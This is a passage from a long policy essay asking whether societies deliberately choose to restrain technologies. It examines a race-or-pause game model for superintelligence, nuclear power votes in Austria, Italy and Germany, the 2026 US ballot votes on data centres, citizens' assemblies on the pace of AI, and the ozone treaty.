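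If the states are unequal, the frontrunner may want to pause while the laggard races. With a lead of 0.2, C at 2 and the other original figures unchanged, the frontrunner has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both do the same, and it prefers to pause whatever the laggard does. But the laggard gets 0.21 by racing against a paused rival and only 0.12 by pausing, so it races. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". The laggard would join the pause only if C reached about 3.6, or if somebody offered it something in return.

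The paper describes σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, and concludes that such doubt favours a pause. The equations don't quite support this, because in them σ measures luck in a race that somebody always wins. A chance that nobody could build superintelligence would reduce the rewards and the dangers of racing by the same proportion, leaving each state's choice unchanged. The 15 per cent risk is also a judgement, based on surveys of researchers. At 5 per cent, C would have to reach 2.9 for a pause between equals to hold.

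States act on the dangers they believe in. The paper argues that governments are taking the loss of control more seriously, and points to Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, an international summit that year and the new AI safety institutes. But the Trump administration has since rescinded Biden's requirements, as Axios noted, and its own controls in June show a fear of hackers rather than of losing control of AI.

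In this model, pausing is also only a safer way to reach superintelligence, since one state still ends up with it when both pause. The model shows that two selfish states might agree to build superintelligence carefully, but it leaves out the option of never building it.

### Whether winning is worth so much

The winner's advantage matters a great deal in these calculations, and *Against racing to AGI* argues that people overestimate it. Leonard Dung co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent, but their arguments differ. A country might need a very long lead to dominate the others. For example, an AI at level 30 might be able to overwhelm a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Long leads are also hard to keep, since current security cannot stop a determined state from stealing a model, and a frightened rival might sabotage or even bomb the data centres. If AI began to improve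 itself very quickly, the leader might pull far ahead, but it would also be more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would win.

Racing also makes safety work harder. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Much of their work is testing whether a model is dangerous, which helps little if nobody will stop when it is, for fear of falling behind.

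The paper argues that no country can be certain its rival will race regardless, because each side's conduct affects the other's. It doesn't say what a country should do if it is certain. In 2025 the paper argued that no real race to AGI between states had begun, since governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. That is less reassuring now that an American president says whoever wins with AI wins.

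One alternative is deterrence, in which each state threatens to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. The paper suggests this might buy time but could also start a war, for instance if one government fired missiles at a building where it wrongly believed a rival was training a superintelligence. The paper favours an agreement with inspections and penalties. In the example with C at 1, a state gains only 0.07 by breaking a joint pause, so a penalty slightly larger than that would deter it if the penalty were certain to be imposed. If inspectors caught only half of all cheats, the penalty would have to be twice as large. Without inspections no penalty would work, so Barnett's monitored data centres matter more to such a deal than another declaration would.

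### Two questions, two results

The five-question test gives very different answers for the use of finished models and the building of new ones.

| | Who may use a finished model | Whether to build more powerful ones |
|---|---|---|
| **Alternative open?** | Yes | Yes for now, though it may be closing |
| **Question taken up for those affected?** | By the American executive, largely in secret | Barely, in early talks between two governments |
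| **Reasons about the overall outcome?** | Yes, about national security | Only general statements about human control |
| **Did events follow?** | Yes, within hours in Anthropic's case | There is no decision to follow |
| **Did it hold?** | Yes, for a few weeks | Does not apply |

The release controls were a real decision, and two companies obeyed them even though doing so did them some harm. The United States made that decision, but users in other countries also lost Fable, and their governments had no say.

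The second question is the weakest point. Conner wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, if they disclose the decision and courts can review it. That would make the choice far more clearly collective, at least for Americans. But the government would still be choosing after a company had decided to build the model, unless Congress also gave it power over training, as Amodei has asked.

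## Public votes: nuclear power since 1978 and data centres in 2026

Neither the American controls on AI models nor the talks with China gave ordinary people a say. Voting is the clearest way to give them one, because everyone answers the same question and their answers are counted. Voters have rejected nuclear power, in one case after the plant had been built.

### The power station that never opened

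In 1971 Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's government decided to build Austria's first nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube. The early opponents included doctors worried about radiation and a health association that had grown out of the racial hygiene movement. Maoist students joined them in 1975. The government hoped to win people over with public debates between experts, but Christian Forstner's chapter in *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe* (Kirchhof, 2020) calls the campaign a failure. The campaign prompted scattered opposition groups to unite, and they dominated the meetings.

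Kreisky wanted the conservative People's Party to share responsibility for starting the plant. The party supported nuclear power in general but doubted this plant's safety, so he called a referendum and promised to resign if he lost. On 5 November 1978, 50.47 per cent voted no. The margin was about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million, so some 15,000 people switching from no to yes would have reversed the result.

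Kreisky did not resign. About a month later, parliament banned nuclear power altogether, with no votes against. Lifting the ban would take a two-thirds majority and another referendum.

It is hard to say how firmly Austrians had rejected nuclear power. Some conservatives who supported it probably voted no to get rid of Kreisky, and many of his own supporters stayed at home. Turnout was 64 per cent, compared with more than 91 per cent at parliamentary elections in the same decade. Voters narrowly refused to start one plant, and politicians turned that into a general ban. But the ban survived another chancellor's attempt to overturn it in 1985, a year before the Chernobyl disaster, and parliament wrote it into the constitution in 1999.

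### How local protests became national policy

Italy held its referendum in November 1987, the year after Chernobyl. The three questions on nuclear energy concerned who could choose sites when regional governments failed to, payments to towns that accepted a power station, and whether the state electricity company could join nuclear projects abroad. Between 70 and 80 per cent took the anti-nuclear side on each. Italy had shut all four of its plants by 1990, although none of the questions was about closing them.

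Germany never held a referendum on nuclear power. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger, traces the German anti-nuclear movement to people who opposed a single plant at Wyhl, in the south-west. Protesters occupied the site in 1975, and their campaign grew into national organisations, including the Green Party. The Greens entered government with the Social Democrats in 1998 and agreed on a slow phase-out. Angela Merkel's government reversed that plan, but decided to close every reactor after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan prompted huge protests. The last reactors shut in April 2023.

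American opponents also started with one site, at Bodega Bay in California, where they stopped a plant in the early 1960s. They never won a national vote, but safety regulators kept adding requirements, sometimes when a plant was already half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, and construction of new ones almost ceased. AI Impacts is unsure whether activists planned this or whether the regulator had no incentive to care if anyone built reactors. If nobody planned it, the United States largely gave up building nuclear plants without ever deciding to, which would show that restraint, like adoption, can be the unplanned sum of separate choices.

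France adopted nuclear power with no more public involvement than that. After the 1973 oil crisis, its government announced a huge building programme without a public or parliamentary debate.

Several of the refusals have since weakened. In 2011, soon after Fukushima, 94 per cent of Italian voters rejected a plan for new reactors. But in September 2026 the Senate gave final approval, by 81 votes to 51, to a law that prepares for them, according to ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026). The law does not yet authorise any reactors. A survey in June found that about 55 per cent of Italians supported new kinds of nuclear plant. Support was highest among people too young to remember Chernobyl.

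Belgium has stopped dismantling its reactors and wants to take them over from their operator, Engie (Stuttgarter Zeitung, *Atomkraft*). German Chancellor Friedrich Merz has heavily criticised his country's 2023 reactor closures, but the reactors remain shut (The European, *What Germany’s Energiewende teaches Europe about power, risk and reality*). Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) treats Germany as the big remaining question. Austria's vote against nuclear power passed by the smallest margin but now looks the most secure.

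### What the refusals cost

AI Impacts reports an estimate that closing half of Germany's nuclear plants added $1.6 billion a year to the cost of running the electricity system and did $1.8 billion a year of climate damage. The closures also caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, because coal replaced some of the lost power. The benefits, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, were only $0.2 billion a year.

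The American figures are larger and more speculative. Suppose different rules had made nuclear electricity $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, and it had replaced coal for a fifth of the country's supply, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year. Americans would have saved $16 billion a year, and air pollution would have killed about 20,000 fewer people annually. Replacing natural gas instead would have saved little money and about 2,000 lives a year. The gas figure matters more today because coal's share of American electricity had fallen to a fifth by 2022.

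The founders of Mechanize would answer that countries can refuse nuclear power because they have coal, gas and dams. They are mostly right about the cost. Germany's losses in money and climate damage come to about $41 per resident a year, which few voters would notice. Italy still used nuclear power, because it became one of Europe's largest buyers of electricity from its neighbours' reactors.

But coal is a much deadlier substitute. It kills about 25 people for every terawatt-hour it produces, compared with 0.03 for nuclear power. By refusing nuclear power, voters and regulators also helped to make it uncompetitive, which is partly why the substitutes looked good. Builders usually learn to make a technology more cheaply as they make more of it, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that opposition from around 1970 slowed this learning.

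These votes are good evidence that the public can overrule an industry that has already invested heavily, but much weaker evidence that people would give up something with no replacement. A household can't tell nuclear electricity from any other kind, whereas more than a billion people would notice if their chatbot disappeared. A ban on superintelligence would be easier to accept in this respect, because nobody has it yet.

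National votes also work less well when the danger crosses borders. Austria had no working nuclear power station in 1986, but Chernobyl's fallout still reached it. AI Impacts notes that the risks of most past technologies grew with how much people built, so a country that stopped half the plants removed about half the danger. If one powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, stopping half of such systems would not be nearly enough.

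### Forty-one measures in ten states

On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them. Its one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, the news site Capital B reported.

Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists questions on outright bans, limits on electricity use, zoning for particular sites, agreements with developers and rules requiring voter approval, as well as non-binding advisory questions. Ohio had 21 of the 41 questions. Voters in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*), while Granville, Piqua and three other towns banned them entirely. The largest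 AI data centres need hundreds of megawatts, so a 25-megawatt limit excludes them but allows ordinary ones.

Voters told reporters that they worried about electricity, water, land use, and noise from cooling systems and generators. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds local control and the speed of the AI build-out. Of these concerns, only the speed of the build-out is about AI itself. A company could address most of the others by paying for its own power supply, recycling its cooling water and building further from houses. Residents who would then change their minds were voting on the local effects of an industrial site, and would have voted the same way on a noisy steelworks.

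The votes could still affect AI, since companies cannot train frontier models without somewhere to put the chips. But a company needs only some towns to agree. Suppose it approaches 100 towns, and each independently has a 40 in 41 chance of refusing, the same rate as the places that voted in November. The chance that all 100 refuse is only about 8 per cent. That estimate is too high, because people tend to demand a vote where they already object to a project. The company would probably find a site, although the search would take time and money.

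Local votes can also add up to less building than people want. For example, ten towns might each gain 1 point from a new data centre anywhere in their region, while the town that hosts it loses 3 points to noise and higher bills. Building it would leave the towns 7 points better off in total, but the host would be 2 points worse off, so each town votes against hosting it. This is Kahn's problem of small decisions in reverse. A developer might solve it by paying the host town enough to outweigh its 2-point loss, and some of the ballot measures were about agreements of this kind.

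So the 41 results are real decisions by 41 communities, but together they are another unplanned sum. A state legislature could instead make a single decision by adopting a temporary ban on new data centres, which companies could not avoid by moving to the next town. In a Bowling Green State University poll in October, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured such a ban, according to Trapnell. After the results, US Senator Edward Markey predicted that technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

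This is roughly how opposition at Wyhl became German policy, though opponents of AI may not have as much time. The first government to include the Greens took office 23 years after the occupation of the site, and the final decision also required a disaster.

### What the public says about superintelligence

The most direct attempt to give the public a veto over AI itself is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which should end only when most scientists agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and when the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed it by November 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety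 Newsletter 65* lists five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and prominent figures from the political left and right among the signatories.

The 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause. This one sets no end date and puts the burden of proof on developers, since the ban would stay in place as long as scientists disagreed or the public was undecided. The requirement for public support means people could refuse superintelligence because they did not want to live with it, even if every expert thought it safe.

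But the statement doesn't specify the electorate, procedure or majority that would establish public agreement. An AI company might cite its hundreds of millions of users as proof of public support, and its critics might cite a poll. In Austria, a margin of less than one percentage point settled the matter only because everyone had accepted in advance that a referendum would decide it.

Polls do show a lot of unease about AI in the United States. A survey quoted in the discussion of plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) found that 64 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI without proof of its safety, and only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent said AI was developing too slowly. According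 to Our World in Data, a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026 found that 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

But a worldwide vote might go differently from an American one. In a 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous.

These polls also don't ask people what they would give up. Someone can think that AI is moving too fast and still oppose a slowdown that China doesn't join, or one that delays a treatment for a sick parent. Frazier (2026) similarly writes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that demand for regulation has surged, but that polls are of limited help in determining what kind people want and who should impose it.

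### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University, thinks that ordinary people could answer such questions if they had time to study them. She favours citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lottery to resemble the wider population. The members hear from experts, discuss the options in small groups and make recommendations. The Cambridge review board of 1976 worked in a similar way, except that the city manager picked its members. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) had already suggested using the method for AI.

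Eleven days after Amodei called for a slower pace, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposed an assembly to help set the pace of frontier AI. Landemore and her co-author, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, want the assembly to represent humanity's diversity and to be independent of both the AI companies and national governments.

Landemore and Tang think the race is a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only for fear that another will. The example from Roussel and his colleagues in which a joint pause and a joint race were both stable has this structure. If *p* is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.50*p* − 0.06(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 0.45*p* + 0.13(1 − *p*). Pausing is better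 only if *p* is above about 0.79, so a state that is 70 per cent sure its rival will pause would still do better to race.

Landemore and Tang conclude that the parties need assurance more than they need a world government to coerce them. They say this requires a way to verify what each side is doing and a witness all sides believe. Evaluators whom a company invites, and who apply that company's own risk limits, cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

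In September, the executives agreed to slow down but did not agree on a limit. An assembly could name one, and nobody could dismiss it as a trick by the leading company. But an assembly could not inspect data centres, so raising *p* from 0.7 to 0.8 would depend mostly on inspectors.

### Who would take part, and who would obey

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay from August, Landemore says she would prefer assemblies in as many countries as possible, ending in a global one, but fears there may not be time. So she proposes a worldwide process in three stages. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do and what it should never do, and would turn the answers into a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft with each other online. Finally, national assemblies, with referendums where possible,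 would feed into a global assembly, probably convened by the United Nations, which could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

Technology companies have consulted the public before. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project worked with about 1,000 Americans to draw up principles for a model, and the resulting model was less biased in some areas than the standard one. In 2022 Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. But the companies kept the power to decide. A small team at Anthropic, with advice from some outside experts, wrote the new constitution for its models that the company published in January 2026.

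The first stage also conflicts with the independence that Landemore asked for a month later, because the companies would own the models used to ask the questions and summarise the replies. She mentions an Economist investigation of 25 leading models, which found that the models' values were often more extreme than those of the average person in the countries surveyed, and that the models tended to understate the world's moral differences. She accepts the first draft as a flawed start for later stages to correct, and compares it to early democratic constitutions, which men wrote without women. That is reasonable if the later stages happen, but otherwise the companies' summary will be the only result.

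Another common objection is that citizens' assemblies are too small. The views of 100 people chosen at random can easily differ from the population's by ten percentage points. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that AI tools could let tens of thousands of people deliberate in small groups, which would reduce the error. But a larger assembly would not make the result easier for powerful countries to accept. If a global assembly of 100 allocated seats by population, China would have about 17 and the United States four, so American politicians would have to let an assembly that was 96 per cent foreign set limits on American companies.

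Landemore does not expect a court to enforce the outcome. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades although many governments violate it. Countries and companies that refused to take part would lose standing, and might lose access to joint safety research and chip supplies. That threat could work on a country that needs to import chips, but it is much weaker against the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced ones. Influence that builds over decades may also come too late.

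Experience with national citizens' assemblies suggests that their effect depends mainly on what happens after they finish. One Project's *How to Make AI* points out that Ireland's assemblies broke long political deadlocks over same-sex marriage and abortion. They did so because the government put both questions to binding referendums, in 2015 and 2018, and voters agreed with the recommendations. In France, 150 citizens spent months working out how to cut greenhouse gas emissions. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but he rejected some, and the government and parliament weakened many others. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* similarly warns that online consultation can attract plenty of participants and still have no influence unless an institution has committed to act.

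Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, takes the French case as evidence that citizens can turn a broad goal into detailed policy. Xiyue would have assemblies decide what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and set limits in advance, but not diagnose urgent technical problems. This division of work seems sensible. An assembly could decide, for example, that a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe is too high, but it would still depend on experts to judge whether a particular model poses that much risk, and experts disagree widely.

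The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that scholars pay too much attention to temporary groups chosen by lottery and too little to lasting publics, which shape how people behave over many years. Austria's experience supports this. The movement that had organised for years before the referendum was still there afterwards to resist attempts to undo the result, whereas a citizens' assembly disbands when its work is done.

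### The test applied

| | Austria, 1978 | US data-centre measures, 2026 | Landemore's assembly, if it met |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alternative open?** | Yes | Yes for each town | Yes, if the main rivals could all slow down |
| **Question taken up for those affected?** | Yes, by referendum | Yes for each town, but not for the country | Yes, for humanity |
| **Reasons about the overall outcome?** | Yes, mixed with party politics | Mostly about the local outcome | Yes, by design |
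| **Did events follow?** | Yes | Too early to say | Nobody has promised to obey |
| **Did it hold?** | Yes, for 48 years | Too early to say | Does not apply |

Italy and Germany also pass the first four questions, although Germany decided through its government and parliament. Italy's refusal of nuclear power held for nearly four decades, and parliament has now begun to undo it. Germany's has held for three years despite growing criticism.

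Landemore's assembly would have the broadest mandate of any body in this history but the least power. To give it power, the American and Chinese governments would have to agree beforehand to follow its decision, and two governments willing to do that might be able to negotiate a limit themselves. An assembly could still help them as one helped Irish politicians, who were reluctant to propose an answer on abortion but could put one to the voters once a group of citizens had proposed it.

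## What the cases share, and whether "decision" is the right word

A global citizens' assembly on AI would have power only if governments promised in advance to obey it. Governments have kept a worldwide promise about one technology. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects living things from the sun's ultraviolet light. Every state has since joined the agreement, and it has held for 39 years. Governments did not need constant restraint to keep it, because the treaty and the laws around it made CFCs a bad business.

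### How the ozone treaty changed what paid

CFCs replaced refrigerants that could catch fire or poison people. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which breaks down ozone. Americans then used nearly half of the world's CFCs. They soon cut their purchases of spray cans by more than half, and their government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. European governments refused to follow. In 1985 British scientists reported a "hole" in the ozone layer above Antarctica, and two years later more than 60 countries met in Montreal. The Americans had proposed cutting CFCs by 95 per cent and the Europeans had proposed a freeze, and they agreed on a cut of 50 per cent.

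*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) attributes American support for the Montreal Protocol to national interest. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, largely by preventing skin cancer. Cutting CFCs without other countries would have cost the same and brought $1,373 billion in benefits. The United States therefore had no reason to leave the cuts to others, and did not face a prisoner's dilemma. But acting alone would mostly have delayed the damage. The agency expected the ozone layer to shrink by 50 per cent by 2100 without controls, by 49 per cent if only the United States acted, and by 1.2 per cent under the treaty.

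Such estimates depend on how one values deaths a century away, and the agency may have wanted the treaty to look good. But even if it had overstated the benefits fiftyfold, the treaty would still have paid for itself.

The calculation looked different to poorer countries, which used few CFCs and wanted more refrigerators. They received ten extra years to comply and a fund that started at $400 million. They also risked losing trade if they stayed out, because Article 4 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* restricts trade with countries outside the treaty.

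Suppose a country would save 2 points by staying out of the treaty and keeping CFCs, but would lose 5 points if all its trading partners were members, and proportionally less if only some were. If members account for 30 per cent of its trade, staying out loses it 1.5 points, so it stays out. If they account for half, staying out would lose it 2.5 points, so it joins. Above 40 per cent, joining is the better choice, and each new member gives the remaining countries more reason to join. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that linking trade to a global problem produces, at best, a coordination game like this one. It therefore matters a great deal which countries join first. Only 46 countries ratified the treaty at first, but they included the United States, France, Germany and Japan, according to the Climate Leadership Council's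 *An International Climate Success Story*.

The same threat may not work elsewhere. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions might lack credibility and legitimacy in a climate treaty. A country loses little by refusing a neighbour's CFC refrigerators. If it threatened to refuse everything the neighbour made with coal power, it would hurt itself too, and the neighbour might not believe the threat.

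The treaty also depended on the chemical industry, above all DuPont, the American company that dominated the CFC market. DuPont argued for years that the science was too uncertain to justify cuts. In September 1986 it supported an international limit, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs, less than a week after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. A DuPont manager told Congress that nobody had mentioned the financial effects that week.

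In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) also find a commercial motive. The American ban on CFC sprays had left the industry with too many factories, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont had identified substitutes by the late 1970s, but it stopped funding the research because the substitutes would cost five to ten times as much as CFCs. No customer would switch while CFCs were on sale, so only governments could create a market for the substitutes. An international limit would do that and also bind DuPont's European rivals. The manager's account of that week in 1988 may still be true, because the company had settled its direction two years earlier.

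Customers could afford the higher price because they needed so little of the chemical. If the coolant in a $500 refrigerator costs $2, a tenfold increase in the coolant's price adds $18 to the price of the refrigerator, or less than 4 per cent.

The Mechanize founders think that restraint depends on having a good substitute. Here, as with solar and wind power, governments helped to create one.

Conscience seems to have played a modest part in governments' decisions. Sunstein finds that the United States, which had pushed hardest for action on ozone, rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement on greenhouse gases, while Britain and other European countries that had resisted action on ozone supported Kyoto. If governments had been acting on principle, the same countries would probably have led both times. The Americans who gave up spray cans in the 1970s are a better example of principle,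 because no one person's cans made a measurable difference to the ozone layer, though giving them up was a small sacrifice.

The 1987 agreement was only a partial solution, as Falkner (2005) notes, but governments tightened it repeatedly and it has worked. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica, according to the 2022 scientific assessment quoted in Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*.

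### Eleven cases and five questions

| | Alternative open? | Question taken up for those affected? | Reasons about the overall outcome? | Did events follow? | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spread of farming** | Not for humanity | No | No | No decision to follow | Does not apply |
| **First atomic bomb** | Yes | By a few officials, for one country | Mainly about winning the war | Yes | Hardly tested |
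| **Limits on nuclear weapons** | Yes | Yes, by treaty | Yes, mixed with self-interest | Largely on spread, partly on arsenals | Mostly on spread |
| **Pause on DNA experiments, 1974** | Yes | By scientists | Yes | Yes | For a few months |
| **Bans on cloning and embryo editing** | Yes | Yes, by many governments | Yes | Yes, with one known exception | So far |
| **Austria's vote on nuclear power** | Yes | Yes, by referendum | Yes, mixed with party politics | Yes | For 48 years |
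| **Ozone treaty** | Yes | Yes, by treaty | Yes, mixed with self-interest | Yes | For 39 years |
| **US data-centre votes, 2026** | For each town | For each town | Mostly local | Too early to say | Too early to say |
| **AI companies' call to slow down** | For a month or two at least | No | Yes, mixed with self-interest | In part | No common rule to keep |
| **US controls on finished AI models** | Yes | By the executive, largely in secret | About national security | Yes | For a few weeks |
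| **Building more powerful AI** | For now | Barely | Only in general statements | No decision to follow | Does not apply |

The ozone treaty is the only case that is clearly a civilisational decision. Austria's vote passes all five questions, but it applied to only one country. The treaty shares a weakness with all treaties, which is that governments negotiated it and some of them did not answer to their people. Still, it covers everyone, and it has outlasted many of the governments that signed it.

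The second question separates the cases best. When a body with some authority took up the matter, events usually followed its decision. The other cases had no decision to follow. Part of this pattern comes from the test itself, because the answer to the fourth question cannot be yes without some kind of decision. But the pattern also shows that deliberate choice about AI most often fails for lack of a body with the authority to take up the matter. The executives who called for a slower pace in September, for example, had no body that could turn their reasons into a rule.

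### What goes with lasting restraint

The next table compares six attempts at restraint whose results are known, at least so far, with the attempt to slow frontier AI.

| | Private gain from not holding back | Substitute | Who had to hold back | Ease of checking | Visible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Staying with foraging** | Large, over generations | None that fed as many people | Every neighbouring group | Easy | Slow and hard to see |
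| **Not spreading the bomb** | Large and immediate | An ally's protection, for some | Dozens of states | Possible with inspectors | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| **Pausing DNA experiments** | Small at first, large within a few years | Safer, weakened bacteria | One field of research | Hard | None |
| **Not cloning people or editing babies** | Small so far | Embryo screening, for most parents | Clinics and laboratories everywhere | Hard before a birth | Failed animal experiments |
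| **Refusing nuclear power in Austria** | Moderate | Coal, gas and dams | One country | Easy | Little before Chernobyl |
| **Giving up CFCs** | Small by 1986 | New chemicals and methods | At first, a few large producers | Fairly easy | The ozone hole, skin cancer |
| **Slowing frontier AI** | Very large, within months | Existing models, for many uses | A few companies and at least two states | Easy for data centres, hard for research | Limited so far |

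Restraint lasted longest where the private gain was small or slow and where a substitute was available. The nuclear bomb is the main exception to the first condition, because it offered a large and immediate advantage and most states still went without it. Many of those states had an ally's protection instead.

Checking compliance seems to matter most when the temptation to cheat is strong. The ban on human cloning has held though hardly anyone inspects fertility clinics for clones, but few governments would trust a nuclear treaty without inspectors. CFCs are unusually easy to monitor because they end up in air that anyone can sample, while a new AI training method can't be detected that way. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

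The number of parties involved matters less than the number able to cause the damage. Every country used CFCs, but a handful of companies made most of them. Visible harm helped start the ozone negotiations, while the 1974 pause began before anyone had been hurt.

Six cases can't establish much. Even if none of the five factors had any effect, and each matched the outcome of a case only as often as a coin toss would, there would still be a 44 per cent chance that at least one factor matched the outcome in five or more of the six cases. The cases are also hand-picked. They are famous, mostly because people were frightened or because the restraint lasted, and quiet failures rarely get listed. Anyone filling in the table also already knows how each case ended. If Austria had started its plant in 1985, they might now rate the gain from nuclear power as large instead of moderate.

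It would be fairer to test the explanations by their predictions. If the bans on edited babies exist because the gains are small, they should start to fail once clinics can reliably sell a large benefit, whereas if moral conviction explains the bans, they should survive.

### Nobody, or a few people

The Mechanize founders hold that competition determines which technologies are adopted and that nobody decides. Their view does not easily explain cases in which governments deliberately supplied a substitute for a technology or reduced the gain from using it, because in those cases a choice came before the incentive.

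If they were right, nobody would be to blame for the arrival of advanced AI, though people could still be to blame for how it arrived, for example if they released a model they knew to be dangerous. In practice, people often use the argument to excuse that kind of conduct too. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, describes each company defending its speed by pointing to a rival that might be less careful.

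Each company may be right that its own work makes little difference, but that doesn't excuse the companies as a group. Suppose five companies are building a dangerous system, and any one of them could delay it by only three months by dropping out. If all five dropped out, there might be no such system for many years. Accepting the excuse from each company would leave nobody responsible for what all five did together. Each company can at least be asked what it did to reach an agreement with the other four.

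O'Sullivan thinks that a few people are deciding and that talk of inevitability hides this. When technology leaders say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, they mean "you can't stop us". He argues that these few people manufacture inevitability through their choices about funding and attention. Investors put money into general AI because they expect it soon, researchers follow the money, and governments avoid regulation for fear of weakening their own companies. Other kinds of AI then get less money, and the prediction comes true because people acted on it.

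Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, made a similar case in a podcast for the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York. She said that people treat AI like the weather, as something they can prepare for but not change. In her view, AI results from the deliberate choices of a very small group of people, who could also choose not to build it. She added that money invested in AI, some of it from taxpayers and pension funds, can't be invested in something else. Her host, Kevin Maloney, said that claims of inevitability give moral cover to business decisions.

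Both critics are right that the builders have far more influence than the users, and so more responsibility. O'Sullivan weakens his case by treating superintelligence as a prophecy whose date keeps being pushed back. He wrote that in December 2025, and AI has advanced rapidly since then. His claim about who holds power does not depend on this, and who builds the technology matters more if it is close.

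O'Sullivan's best example is the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. The board said that he had not been candid with it. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them and Altman, and within days he was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. O'Sullivan takes this as proof that money decides. It also shows that a small group with full legal authority could make a decision and then have it reversed. A few executives make very large decisions about what their companies build next, but as the months after September showed, they do not control the overall speed of the race.

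### Order without a plan

Some people would see no problem in that. Adam Ferguson, a philosopher of the Scottish Enlightenment, wrote in 1767 that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Nobody planned English grammar, for example, and it works well enough.

Friedrich Hayek turned this observation into an argument against central planning. In his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", he pointed out that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and much of it concerns particular places and moments. No planning office could collect it all in time. Prices let people use it anyway. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without needing to know why.

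Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) are far more worried about AI than Hayek's followers tend to be, but in *Gradual Disempowerment* they give coffee as an example of the same thing. People in rich countries can buy a cup whenever they like because farmers, shippers and baristas, mostly working for their own benefit, keep supplying it.

For most uses of AI, the argument for leaving adoption to individual buyers is strong. Nobody in a ministry knows whether a chatbot will help a particular dentist with her records. She can try one for a month and cancel it if it doesn't, and her competitors can learn from the result. A committee that had to approve every use in advance would be slow and often wrong.

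The argument gets weaker as mistakes become harder to undo, because trial and error requires that people survive the errors. Prices also reflect only what buyers and sellers take into account. Ithaca's fares did not show what residents would have paid to keep the train as a fallback, and the price of a chatbot subscription does not include a small risk to people who never signed up. Hayek accepted the general point in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he wrote that the price system cannot deal with harms such as factory smoke, and that a ban on certain poisonous substances is compatible with competition.

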